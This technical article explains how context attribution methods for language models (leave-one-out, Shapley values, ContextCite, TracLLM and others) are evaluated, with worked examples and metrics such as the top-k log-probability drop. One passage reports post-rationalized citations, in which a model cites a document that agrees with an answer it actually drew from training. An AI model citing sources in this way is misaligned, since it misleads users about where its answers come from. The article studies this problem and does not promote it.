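# Evaluating the accuracy of context attribution methods

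## What a context attribution score claims

Context attribution traces a statement that a language model wrote back to the parts of its input that led the model to write it. Language models often answer questions from text in their input, such as a news article, a contract, or web pages that a search engine has just returned. The last case is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The user has no obvious way to tell which passage an answer came from, or whether it came from any passage at all.

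An attribution method gives each part of the input text a score meant to show how responsible it is for the model's answer. People use these scores to check answers, to debug systems, and to find text that an attacker has slipped into the input. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known debugging case in which Google's AI search summaries answered a question about cheese not sticking to pizza by suggesting glue in the sauce. The source was a joke comment on Reddit that had ended up in the model's input. That comment was easy to recognise as the responsible text once someone had found it, but with most answers the responsible text is harder to recognise, so the scores need testing.

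### Context, source, target statement and score

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named the problem and gave its usual formal statement. The *context* $C$ is the text that the model receives along with a query $Q$. Whoever runs the attribution splits $C$ into $d$ *sources*, $s_1, \dots, s_d$, which may be documents, paragraphs, sentences or single words. The model writes its response $R$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in $R$ gives $p(R \mid C, Q)$, the probability that the model writes exactly $R$ given $C$ and $Q$. An attribution method is any function that takes the $d$ sources and returns a real number for each, called its *attribution score*.

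Often someone wants to trace the origin of only part of the response, perhaps one sentence or one date. That part is the *target statement*. Its probability is conditional on the query, the context and the response text that precedes it.

This definition requires numbers that signify "importance" but leaves importance undefined. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) notes that there are many notions of importance, each leading to a different method. Most papers fill this gap by assuming that if a source led the model to a statement, removing the source should make the statement less probable. Researchers call a run of the model with some sources removed or hidden an *ablation*. On this reading, a high score means that the model would have been less likely to write the statement if the source had been missing.

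That claim is still incomplete because it doesn't specify what else stays in the context when the passage is removed. Two methods can differ on this and therefore disagree about which source matters most, even though both are correct.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two separate activities that had both been called "attribution". *Corroborative attribution* identifies the sources that support a statement. It tests whether the statement appears word for word in a source, paraphrases it, or follows from it. This test compares only the two texts, so the same sources would corroborate the statement if a different model had written it. *Contributive attribution* identifies the sources that caused a particular model to produce the statement.

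Worledge and colleagues define contributive attribution for training data, comparing the model with one trained without the source in question. They suggest the parallel question for text in the context only in an appendix, asking what the model would have written if the source had not been there. Context attribution, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the term, is an attempt to answer that question.

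Corroborative and contributive attribution need to be distinguished because they can give different results when a model misreads a source. For example, a context might contain the sentence "The council approved the bridge in 1928 and opened it three years later", and a model might answer that the bridge opened in 1928. Nothing in the context supports this answer, so a perfect corroborative method returns nothing. But the model would have had little reason to write 1928 without that sentence, so a perfect contributive method ranks it first. Someone trying to find out why the answer is wrong needs to see the sentence, while someone checking whether the answer is right needs to know that the context doesn't support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a case of this type to explain why they study contributive attribution.

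A document can also support an answer without having contributed to it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes a medical assistant that answers a question about drug interactions from what it learned in training (its *parametric knowledge*), then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization and reports that up to 57% of the citations examined were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added a control to an existing method and found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. The two results need not conflict, because 57% is an upper figure, but even the lower rate is high for something that readers take as proof of where an answer came from.

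A source can also support a false statement. The Reddit joke about glue caused the advice and, read literally, supports it, but the advice is still bad.

Within contributive attribution, Worledge and colleagues also distinguish between how much less probable the original wording becomes without the source and whether the model would write something with a different meaning. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If the model wrote "3,475,000 meters" without the source, only the wording would have changed. If it wrote "At least 3,000 kilometers", the content would have changed too. Context attribution methods that rerun the model generally track the probability of the original wording. As Worledge and colleagues point out about such measures, this probability can change a lot without any change in what the answer means.

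### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing record

A second pair of terms describes the attributions themselves. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) stresses that an explanation can have either property without the other. Its example is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. The generator's output may persuade people because it learned from persuasive explanations, but nothing ties that output to the model whose decision it is supposed to explain. The paper argues that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In context attribution, a faithful method names the sources the model used, while a plausible one names sources a person would accept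 as good evidence. A method that always picked the sentence most similar to the answer would look sensible on many questions without using the model at all.

People can judge plausibility by reading. Faithfulness is harder to judge because there is no record of what a language model used, only a very large set of intermediate numbers with no labels such as "taken from sentence 3". In a transformer, the architecture that these methods assume, the computation for each new token can draw on all the tokens before it, and their contributions blend as they pass from layer to layer. The output does not help either because, as van Dort and Heuss point out, a model can produce identical text whether it took a fact from a document or recalled it from training.

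They conclude that one has to look inside the model, and their own experiment is a good test of how much this can reveal. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, short factual questions, each once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied intermediate activations from one run into the other and measured how far this shifted the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence. The decision to cite depended on many components spread across the layers, and relied heavily on whether the entity named in the question also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer itself were not among the most decisive. This is evidence that a citation and the answer it accompanies can come from separate processes. But the experiment does not directly record what the model used, because swapping activations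 is itself an intervention that requires choosing what to swap and what to measure. They also note that it locates components without establishing the pathways between them.

So every test of an attribution method needs a proxy for the truth. Some evaluators remove the highest-scored sources and measure how far the statement's log-probability falls (the top-k drop), or check whether the scores predict the effects of random removals (the linear datamodeling score, LDS). Others insert a text whose role they already know, or compare the scores with sources that people have marked as correct. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so conclusions about faithfulness can vary with the task and the model.

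*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) explicitly treats the measured effects of ablations as the ground truth for both training and evaluating its method. This is consistent, but a good evaluation result shows only that the method predicts the effects of ablations well. Even perfect agreement would not establish whether ablations capture what the model used when the context was intact.

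### The methods under test

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compares ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley as representative methods. These build on two older ideas, leave-one-out and the Shapley value. Other methods need less compute and use signals from inside the model or from the text alone.

*Leave-one-out* removes one source, keeps everything else, and records the fall in log-probability:

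$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

Leave-one-out is the most literal version of the removal claim, and it requires one run of the model per source plus one for the full context. AttriBoT approximates the same scores with less computation. It reuses stored computation for the text before the removed source, scores whole paragraphs before scoring sentences within the promising ones, and uses a small model from the same family in place of the large one. Liu and colleagues report speedups of more than 300 times. They grade AttriBoT on how well it recovers the sources whose leave-one-out scores are high outliers, so their tests treat leave-one-out as the ground truth.

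ContextCite removes many sources at once. It draws random subsets of the context, keeping each source with probability one half, and measures the probability of the response under each subset. It then fits a *surrogate model*, a linear formula that predicts the logit-transformed probability from which sources are present. The formula's weights are the scores. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter for any one statement. This reduces the number of runs needed. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

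The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine adding the sources to an empty context one at a time and noting how much each one raises a value $v$, such as the probability of the answer or its logarithm. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of adding:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq C \setminus \{s_i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(d-|A|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(A \cup \{s_i\}) - v(A)\bigr]$$

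The number of subsets doubles with each additional source, so for long contexts practitioners sample random orders instead of going through them all.

TracLLM uses a search to make this sort of calculation practical for long contexts. It divides the context into groups, scores each group, discards those with low scores, splits the rest in half and repeats until only single texts remain. Wang and colleagues also adjust the scoring in two ways. They average only the largest of a text's marginal contributions (the top fifth, for instance), because a text may matter only when a companion text is already present, and they take the maximum of the scores from different attribution methods. The resulting scores are useful for ranking texts, but they are no longer Shapley values and don't add up to a fixed total.

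*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works on individual tokens. It stores every token of the context with a numerical representation of the words before it. For a given token of the response, it looks up the stored entries with the most similar preceding words, and these vote on what the token should be. The Shapley values are exact, but they divide credit for the outcome of this vote, so the method's name can mislead. The method never removes a source and reruns the language model, so its link to what the model did depends on how well the vote imitates the model.

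Some attribution methods score sources using the model's attention weights. Each *attention head*, a small component of a transformer, assigns weights to earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. *Averaged attention* takes the mean of these weights over all heads and layers and adds them up for each source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but quite poorly on Phi-3-mini. AT2, the method of *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also uses attention weights but gives each head its own learned coefficient. Its one-off training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less time than a single run.

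*Gradient* methods measure how sensitive the log-probability of the statement is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each context token, then add up the sizes of these sensitivities for each source. Deleting a sentence is not a tiny change, so a gradient can at best approximate its effect. *Text similarity* takes even less compute. A separate program turns each source and the statement into vectors and scores the source by the angle between them. This calculation doesn't use the language model, so two models that gave the same answer for different reasons would receive the same scores. That makes similarity closer to a corroborative method than to a contributive one.

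### A worked example with four sources

A small invented case makes the differences concrete. Nobody measured the probabilities below on a real model; they are stipulations, chosen so that the arithmetic fits on a page. The question is "In what year did the bridge designed by Ada Holt open?", the model's answer is "1931", and the context has four sources:

- s1: "The Eastgate bridge opened in 1931"
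- s2: "Traffic first crossed the Eastgate bridge in 1931"
- s3: "Ada Holt designed the Eastgate bridge"
- s4: "The river floods in most springs"

The target statement is the answer itself, and its probability depends on the sources present as follows. Adding or removing s4 changes nothing.

| Sources present | Probability of "1931" |
|---|---|
| s3 and at least one of s1, s2 | 0.80 |
| s1 or s2 (or both), without s3 | 0.40 |
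| s3, without s1 and s2 | 0.05 |
| none of s1, s2, s3 | 0.04 |

We would expect the same pattern from a reasonable reader. The year has to come from s1 or s2. Without s3, the model can only guess that the Eastgate bridge is the one meant, and without a year in the context, it has almost no basis for an answer.

The leave-one-out scores compare the probability under the full context, 0.80, with the probability after each removal. Removing s1 leaves s2 and s3, so the probability stays at 0.80 and the score is $\ln(0.80/0.80) = 0$. The same holds for s2. Removing s3 halves the probability, which gives $\ln(0.80/0.40) = 0.69$, and removing s4 gives 0.

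For the Shapley values, let $v$ be the natural logarithm of the probability. Source s4 never changes the probability, so its value is 0 and we can leave it out without affecting the other values. We can add the other three sources in six orders. Each row below shows how much each source raises the log-probability when it is added.

| Order of adding | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s2, s3 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.69 |
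| s1, s3, s2 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.69 |
| s2, s1, s3 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| s2, s3, s1 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| s3, s1, s2 | 2.77 | 0 | 0.22 |
| s3, s2, s1 | 0 | 2.77 | 0.22 |
| Average | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0.54 |

Each entry is the log of the factor by which adding a sentence multiplies the answer's probability. The first sentence added that gives the year raises the probability from 0.04 to 0.40, which is $\ln 10 = 2.30$, or from 0.05 to 0.80 if the designer sentence, s3, is already there, which is $\ln 16 = 2.77$. The designer sentence adds $\ln(0.05/0.04) = 0.22$ when it comes first and $\ln 2 = 0.69$ when it comes after a sentence with the year. Every row adds up to $\ln(0.80/0.04)$, or about 3.00, which is the total change in log probability from the empty context to the full one. The three averages add up to the same total, apart from rounding.

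| Method | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 0 |

Leave-one-out ranks the designer sentence first and gives the two sentences that contain the answer the same score as the one about floods, while the Shapley value ranks the two answer sentences highest. Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out gives s1 a zero because s2 still supplies the year when s1 alone is removed. The Shapley value of 1.23 is an average of a sentence's effect over many smaller contexts, most of which the model was not given when it wrote "1931".

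The choice of unit can also change the ranking, even when the model's behaviour and the attribution method stay the same. Wang and colleagues give plain probability as an example of the value to be divided. With probabilities in place of logarithms, the same six orders yield about 0.245 for s1, 0.245 for s2 and 0.27 for s3, and the designer sentence moves into first place. In logarithms, the rise from 0.04 to 0.40 is more than three times as large as the rise from 0.40 to 0.80, whereas in plain probability the second rise is slightly larger.

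## Choosing the sources, the target statement and the way to remove text

Before computing any metric, an evaluator has to decide how to divide the context into sources, which words of the answer to trace, how to remove a source, and how to measure the resulting change in the model's output. As the bridge example showed, the unit of measurement can change the order of the scores, and so can the other choices.

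### The size of a source

In the ContextCite experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly used sentences as sources, splitting the text with a standard program. Contexts averaged 32 sources in CNN DailyMail, a summarization dataset of news articles; 42 in Hotpot QA, whose questions require facts from several short documents; and 166 in TyDi QA, where the context is a whole Wikipedia article. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) also chose sentences, as a compromise between single tokens, which create far more possible subsets, and paragraphs, which make it harder to see which part of the text mattered.

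Using larger sources can reverse a ranking. Suppose s1 and s2, the two sentences that date the Eastgate bridge to 1931, come from the same web page, and the evaluator scores pages instead of sentences. Removing that page removes both statements of the year and lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.80 to 0.05. The page's leave-one-out score is $\ln 16 = 2.77$, against 0.69 for the page that names the designer. The page with the date therefore ranks first, whereas leave-one-out ranked the designer sentence first when the sources were sentences.

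Smaller sources can also make attribution less accurate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite with single words as sources on DROP, a benchmark of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage. ContextCite still matched or outperformed the other methods, but its LDS was lower than with sentences. They offer two possible explanations. A statement may depend on many words, which a formula with only a few non-zero weights fits poorly. Words also depend on each other more than sentences do, so adding up separate weights may not predict the effect of removing several words at once. In "a 26-yard field goal", for example, "yard" is of little use without "26".

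Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't establish either, because the sentence-level results came from other datasets, so the size of the sources and the type of question changed together. The later evaluation of AT2 avoids this problem by using both tokens and sentences from the same datasets.

Using sentences as sources still requires deciding how to handle document titles. In Hotpot QA, where documents have titles, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept each title in the context as long as one sentence of its document remained. Removing the last remaining sentence therefore removes the title too, and the measured effect is that of removing both.

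### The target statement

For a target statement that runs from token $r_i$ to token $r_j$, ContextCite uses the probability

$$p(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

The evaluator changes the context $C$ but leaves the earlier part of the answer, $r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}$, as the model first wrote it. The log-probabilities of successive statements then add up to that of the whole answer, so the drop for the whole answer is the sum of the drops for its statements. In a long summary, a source that determines one short sentence can therefore rank below one that slightly affects every sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoided this by splitting each response into sentences, evaluating the attributions for each sentence separately and averaging the results.

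Holding the earlier text of the response fixed can hide a source's influence on later sentences, which they illustrate with the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The context mentions the year of birth but not the age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first sentence has a probability of 0.80 when the birth sentence is in the context and 0.02 when it isn't. Removing the birth sentence then lowers the first sentence's log-probability by $\ln 40 = 3.69$. The second sentence might have a probability of 0.90 in both cases, because the evaluator leaves "He was born in 1990" in the response and the model can infer the age from it. Its log-probability doesn't fall, so the attribution suggests that the age came from nowhere in the context.

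The metrics have the same problem if they also hold the earlier text fixed. The top-k drop for the second sentence will then be close to zero whichever source the method picks, so a method that correctly traces the age to the birth sentence will score about the same as one that picks a sentence at random.

One way around this is to count earlier parts of the output as sources. In their work on AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute a reasoning model's final answer to the intermediate thoughts it writes beforehand, as well as to any context. In the birth example, this approach would trace the age to the first sentence of the response, and a second attribution would trace that sentence to the context.

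### Deleting, hiding and replacing

ContextCite deletes a source and joins up the remaining text. This method is simple and works even when the evaluator can't see inside the model. But sentences often depend on each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the evaluator deletes the middle sentence, "He" refers to John. If the question was which city Charlie sometimes visits, this deletion would make the answer "San Francisco" much less likely, although the deleted sentence doesn't mention San Francisco. The sentence mattered because it showed who "He" was, but the score doesn't show whether a sentence mattered for this reason or because it contained the answer.

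Deletion also shifts all later text to earlier positions. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) gives this as a reason to instead alter the model's attention mask, the setting that controls which earlier tokens the model can use. AT2 also uses a mask, which blocks attention to a source's tokens in every layer and attention head while leaving the remaining tokens in their positions.

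Such a mask causes the same problem with the pronoun as deletion. If no later token can draw on the sentence about Charlie, the model can connect "He" only with John. An evaluator could instead block only the answer's tokens from drawing on the source. The model's representation of the third sentence would then keep any information it had taken from the second, so "He" might still point to Charlie. But this would measure only the source's direct effect on the answer.

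*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) draws a related distinction between letting the model recompute its attention weights after the input is altered and reusing the weights from the original run. In the bridge example, a model that recomputes its attention after s1 is removed can get the year from s2. With the original weights, it can't shift its attention to s2, so removing s1 might lower the probability of "1931" even though s2 is still there.

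A third option is to replace the source with a placeholder, which keeps the text about the same length. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses replacement in its tests and warns that results depend on the type of perturbation, so evaluators should compare methods only under identical perturbations.

### The objection that altered inputs are unnatural

All of these operations can produce *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning text unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model's answer changes, the cause may be the unusual input rather than the lost information.

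Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, made the classic case for this objection with image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-50 network on the ImageNet photographs, and it classified 76.68% of test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they also made this replacement in the training images and trained a new network from scratch, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough information for most of the original accuracy, but the first network had been unable to use it.

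Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), tests an attribution method by replacing the pixels it ranks highest in both the training and the test images, then training new networks on the result. If the method is good, accuracy should fall steeply even after retraining. They checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, using the worst possible ranking, with the useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until three quarters of the features had been removed and only useful ones remained. When ROAR was applied to real images, many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

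Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the attributions, and that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR's scores have a persistent "blurriness bias" and urges more caution in using them as a benchmark. For context attribution, the change of network seems the most serious of these problems, because the aim is to explain why a particular model gave a particular answer, and a model retrained on damaged text might answer for other reasons. Retraining a large language model this way would also take a prohibitive amount of compute, given that the image study trained five networks for each setting.

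Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured the problem directly in language models. They took short texts from a sentiment dataset and altered the words that an attribution method ranked highest. They counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open model, one fine-tuned on the task and the other trained for general instruction following. The ranges below cover three attribution methods.

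| How the words were altered | Out-of-distribution, fine-tuned model | Out-of-distribution, instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Attention to them set to zero | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Rewritten fluently by another model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

Placeholders gave the worst results for the instruction-following model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out that masking suits models trained to fill in gaps, whereas Gemma learned to predict the next token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces single words with a mask token (such as "green" in "He is a green hand") and describes the method as free of out-of-distribution artifacts. The Gemma figures cast doubt on that description but don't refute it, because the two papers use different set-ups. Anyone relying on it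 for a model that predicts the next token should check it first.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh prefer the fluent rewrites. Their procedure masks the top-ranked 10% of tokens and has a second model fill the gaps with text meant to change the first model's verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the procedure masks another 10%, up to half the text. The attribution method that needs the fewest changes ranks highest. The ranking of methods stayed consistent across three rewriting models but differed considerably under the cruder replacements. A drawback of fluent rewriting is that it replaces the old information with new information. It therefore shows what happens when a review's content changes, while context attribution is usually about what happens when a source is missing.

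A more recent approach makes the removal random. In the metrics that Huang and Chan examine, each token survives with a probability equal to its attribution score (or one minus the score, when the aim is to remove the important tokens), and the evaluator replaces the vectors of the other tokens with zeros. Huang and Chan found that this favours methods with high scores overall. If one method scores four tokens at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, an average of 3.2 tokens survive. If another scores them at 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, only 0.8 do. In a test of whether the important tokens are enough to preserve the output, the first method benefits simply from keeping more text. Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that the average survival probability over the $m$ tokens equals a common target $\pi$:

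$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't by itself make the input more natural, because no word has a vector of zeros.

The objection may matter less for context attribution, because the Gemma test altered individual words in short texts, whereas ContextCite removes whole sentences from much longer texts and leaves the rest grammatical. The random baseline of Pan and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that a missing sentence alone hardly disturbs the model. On Hotpot QA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing one random sentence lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.024, compared with 0.521 for the sentence that their method ranked first. This result is less reassuring for random ablations, which typically remove about half the context at once. In either case, removing the same amount of text at random is a control that takes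 little compute.

### The scale of the outcome

After removing a source, the evaluator must measure how much the output changed. The most direct measure is the fall in the log-probability of the target statement, summed over its tokens. This sum grows with the length of the statement. If removing a source lowers the probability of every token from 0.9 to 0.6, the log-probability falls by $\ln 1.5 = 0.405$ per token. The total fall is 4.05 for a ten-token statement and 40.5 for a hundred-token statement, even though the source matters equally to each token in both.

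Pan and colleagues divide by the number of tokens, which gives 0.405 in both cases. Their log-probability drops for ContextCite lie between 0.36 and 1.19. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* reports drops between 18 and 144 for the same method. A drop of 144 means that the probability shrank by a factor of about $10^{63}$. That is possible for a whole long answer but hardly credible as an average per token, so these figures are almost certainly sums over tokens. Most of the roughly hundredfold gap between the two papers therefore probably comes from the unit rather than from how well ContextCite worked.

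Averaging doesn't fully remove the effect of length. If the model answers "1931" in a single token, removing s1 and s2 together causes a drop of 2.77 whether we sum or average. If it writes a ten-token sentence in which only the year depends on the context, the sum is still 2.77 but the average is 0.28. Averaging shrinks the drop for wordy answers when one token carries the information, while summing inflates it for long answers when every token depends on the source. The choice doesn't affect the ranking within a single answer, because averaging divides every drop by the same number, but it matters when averaging drops over a dataset or comparing two papers.

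ContextCite fits its surrogate model to the *logit*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1 and a linear formula can. The logit gives much more weight to changes near certainty:

| Change in probability | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 3.21 |
| 0.80 to 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| 0.05 to 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

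The first and last rows are almost equal in log-probability, but in logits the first is fourteen times as large as the last. The two scales nearly agree for long answers, because $p$ is tiny and $1-p$ is close to 1. Leave-one-out ranks an answer's sources in the same order on all three scales, because each scale rises whenever the probability does. With methods that average or fit over many ablations, the order can change from one scale to another, as the Shapley values for the bridge showed.

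Raw scores also can't be compared between answers. In three randomly chosen ContextCite examples, all with Llama-3-8B, the highest-ranked source scored 34.3 for a statement in a news summary, 1.82 for an answer about a musician and 0.039 for one about a politician's party. A rule like "treat anything above 1 as important" would flag several sources for the summary and none for the answer about the politician.

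All of these scales depend on the original wording rather than its meaning. Pan and colleagues add a measure that compares meaning. They remove the top-ranked sources, have the model write a new answer, and compare it with the original using BERTScore, which rates the similarity of two texts from vector representations of their words. Lower similarity counts as better attribution. Because the model writes the whole answer again, this measure can also detect the indirect dependence in the birth example, where removing the year of birth from the context would probably remove the age from the new answer as well.

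Regeneration also has weaknesses. A large change in probability can leave the regenerated answer unchanged. For example, removing the designer sentence from the bridge context halves the probability of "1931" to 0.40, but a model that always picks the most likely answer will still write "1931" unless another answer has a probability above 0.40. BERTScore measures similarity over the whole text, so it may score "The bridge opened in 1928" as very close to "The bridge opened in 1931", although the year, the only fact that matters, has changed.

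The choice between the two measures can change which method wins. Pan and colleagues compared ContextCite with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of ablations, on Hotpot QA using the model Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the sentence SHAP ranked highest caused a larger drop in log-probability than removing ContextCite's top sentence (0.628 against 0.541). But removing ContextCite's top sentence changed the regenerated answer slightly more, with a similarity of 0.490 against 0.504 for SHAP. The two measures also favored different methods when three or five sentences were removed, though the differences in similarity were then only 0.001 and 0.005, too small to say much about which method is better.

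## Removing the top-ranked sources

Once an evaluator has settled on the sources, the target statement and the way of removing text, the most direct test of an attribution method is to remove the sources it ranks highest and see how much less probable the answer becomes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the result the *top-k log-probability drop*. The evaluator ranks the sources by score, removes the top $k$ together, runs the model to get the log-probability of the same answer, and subtracts this from the original log-probability. If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored sources, then

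$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T_k, Q)$$

A larger drop counts in the method's favour. To compare methods, the evaluator averages the drops over many answers. The test itself takes little compute, however long the scores took to compute. For each answer, it needs one run on the full context, then one more run per method for each value of $k$.

### The test on the bridge example

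In the bridge example, leave-one-out gave the designer sentence, s3, a score of 0.69 and every other sentence a score of zero. With $k=1$, the evaluator therefore removes s3, and the probability of "1931" falls from 0.80 to 0.40, a drop of 0.69 in log-probability. The Shapley value ranks the two date sentences, s1 and s2, joint first. If the evaluator removes either one, the other still supplies the year, so the drop is 0.

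With $k=2$ the result reverses. The Shapley value removes both date sentences, which lowers the probability to 0.05, and the drop is 2.77. Leave-one-out removes s3 and one of the three sources tied at zero. Whichever of the three it removes, at least one date sentence remains, so the probability stays at 0.40 and the drop stays at 0.69.

Ties begin to affect the result at $k=3$. If leave-one-out removes both date sentences along with s3, the probability falls to 0.04 and the drop is 3.00. If it removes the flood sentence s4 instead of one of the date sentences, the drop is 0.69. The date sentences and s4 have the same score, so either outcome is possible. Breaking the tie at random gives an average drop of 1.46, but if the software keeps tied sources in their original order, the drop is 3.00.

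Real evaluations have the same problem, because ContextCite's fitting procedure sets most weights to zero. In the example about the politician's party, the third-ranked source had a score that rounded to zero, so at $k=3$ or $k=5$ some of the sources removed would have depended on the tie-breaking rule. Breaking ties by original order would remove earlier sentences first, and in a news article these often contain the main facts. It seems safer to break ties at random, average over several draws, and report having done this.

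### Leave-one-out at k = 1 and beyond

No method can beat exact leave-one-out at $k=1$, because the leave-one-out scores are the very drops that the test measures. If another method ranks source $j$ first, its drop is the leave-one-out score $\tau_j$, and

$$\tau_j \le \max_i \tau_i$$

The right-hand side is the drop that leave-one-out achieves. Since this holds for each answer, it also holds for the average over any dataset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accordingly call leave-one-out an "oracle" for this case. The guarantee holds only if the scores and the test use the same target statement and remove text in the same way. It doesn't extend to AttriBoT, which only approximates the scores.

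A comparison at $k=1$ therefore measures only how close other methods come to leave-one-out's choice of a single source, not whether leave-one-out gives a better account of the model than the Shapley value does. This is still useful if the other methods need fewer runs, because exact leave-one-out takes one run per source, which would be 872 runs for the longest context that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used.

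Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, propose a way to estimate all the leave-one-out scores with fewer runs. They fade out each source through the attention mask and use derivatives of the answer's log-probability, taken in random directions, to predict the effect of removing it completely. If the higher-order terms of this expansion shrink fast enough (a condition they call stability), the number of runs needed for an error of order $\varepsilon$ grows like $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on the number of sources. For the test at $k=1$, if every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true score, removing the source with the highest estimate would cause a drop within $2\varepsilon$ of the largest possible.

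There is little evidence that this works in practice. Liaw and colleagues tried it on one prompt with twelve passages and a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and they acknowledge that removing each passage in turn may be faster at that size. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and each run takes more computation than an ordinary one.

For larger $k$, leave-one-out would still be unbeatable if the drop $D(A)$ from removing a set of sources $A$ always equalled the sum of the drops from removing each source alone. The $k$ sources with the largest single drops would then form the best set of size $k$. In the bridge example, however, removing sources together can cause a larger or smaller drop than adding their separate effects would predict. Removing s1 and s2 separately gives two drops of 0, but removing them together gives 2.77. Adding the 0.69 for s3 to that joint drop predicts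 3.47 for all three, but the actual drop is 3.00.

Recomputing the leave-one-out scores after each removal doesn't help here either. Once s3 is removed, either s1 or s2 is still enough without the other, so both score zero again. To be sure of finding the best set, an evaluator would have to try every set of size $k$. A context of 42 sentences, the average in Hotpot QA, has 11,480 sets of three and 850,668 sets of five. So in practice evaluators don't know the largest possible drop at $k=3$ or $k=5$, and even the best-scoring method may produce a much smaller one.

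### Keeping only the top-ranked sources

The top-k drop closely resembles an older test for text classifiers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the snippets of text that support the correct label. They call such snippets *rationales*, and they proposed two measures of whether a rationale picked out by an attribution method had influenced the classifier. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

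$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

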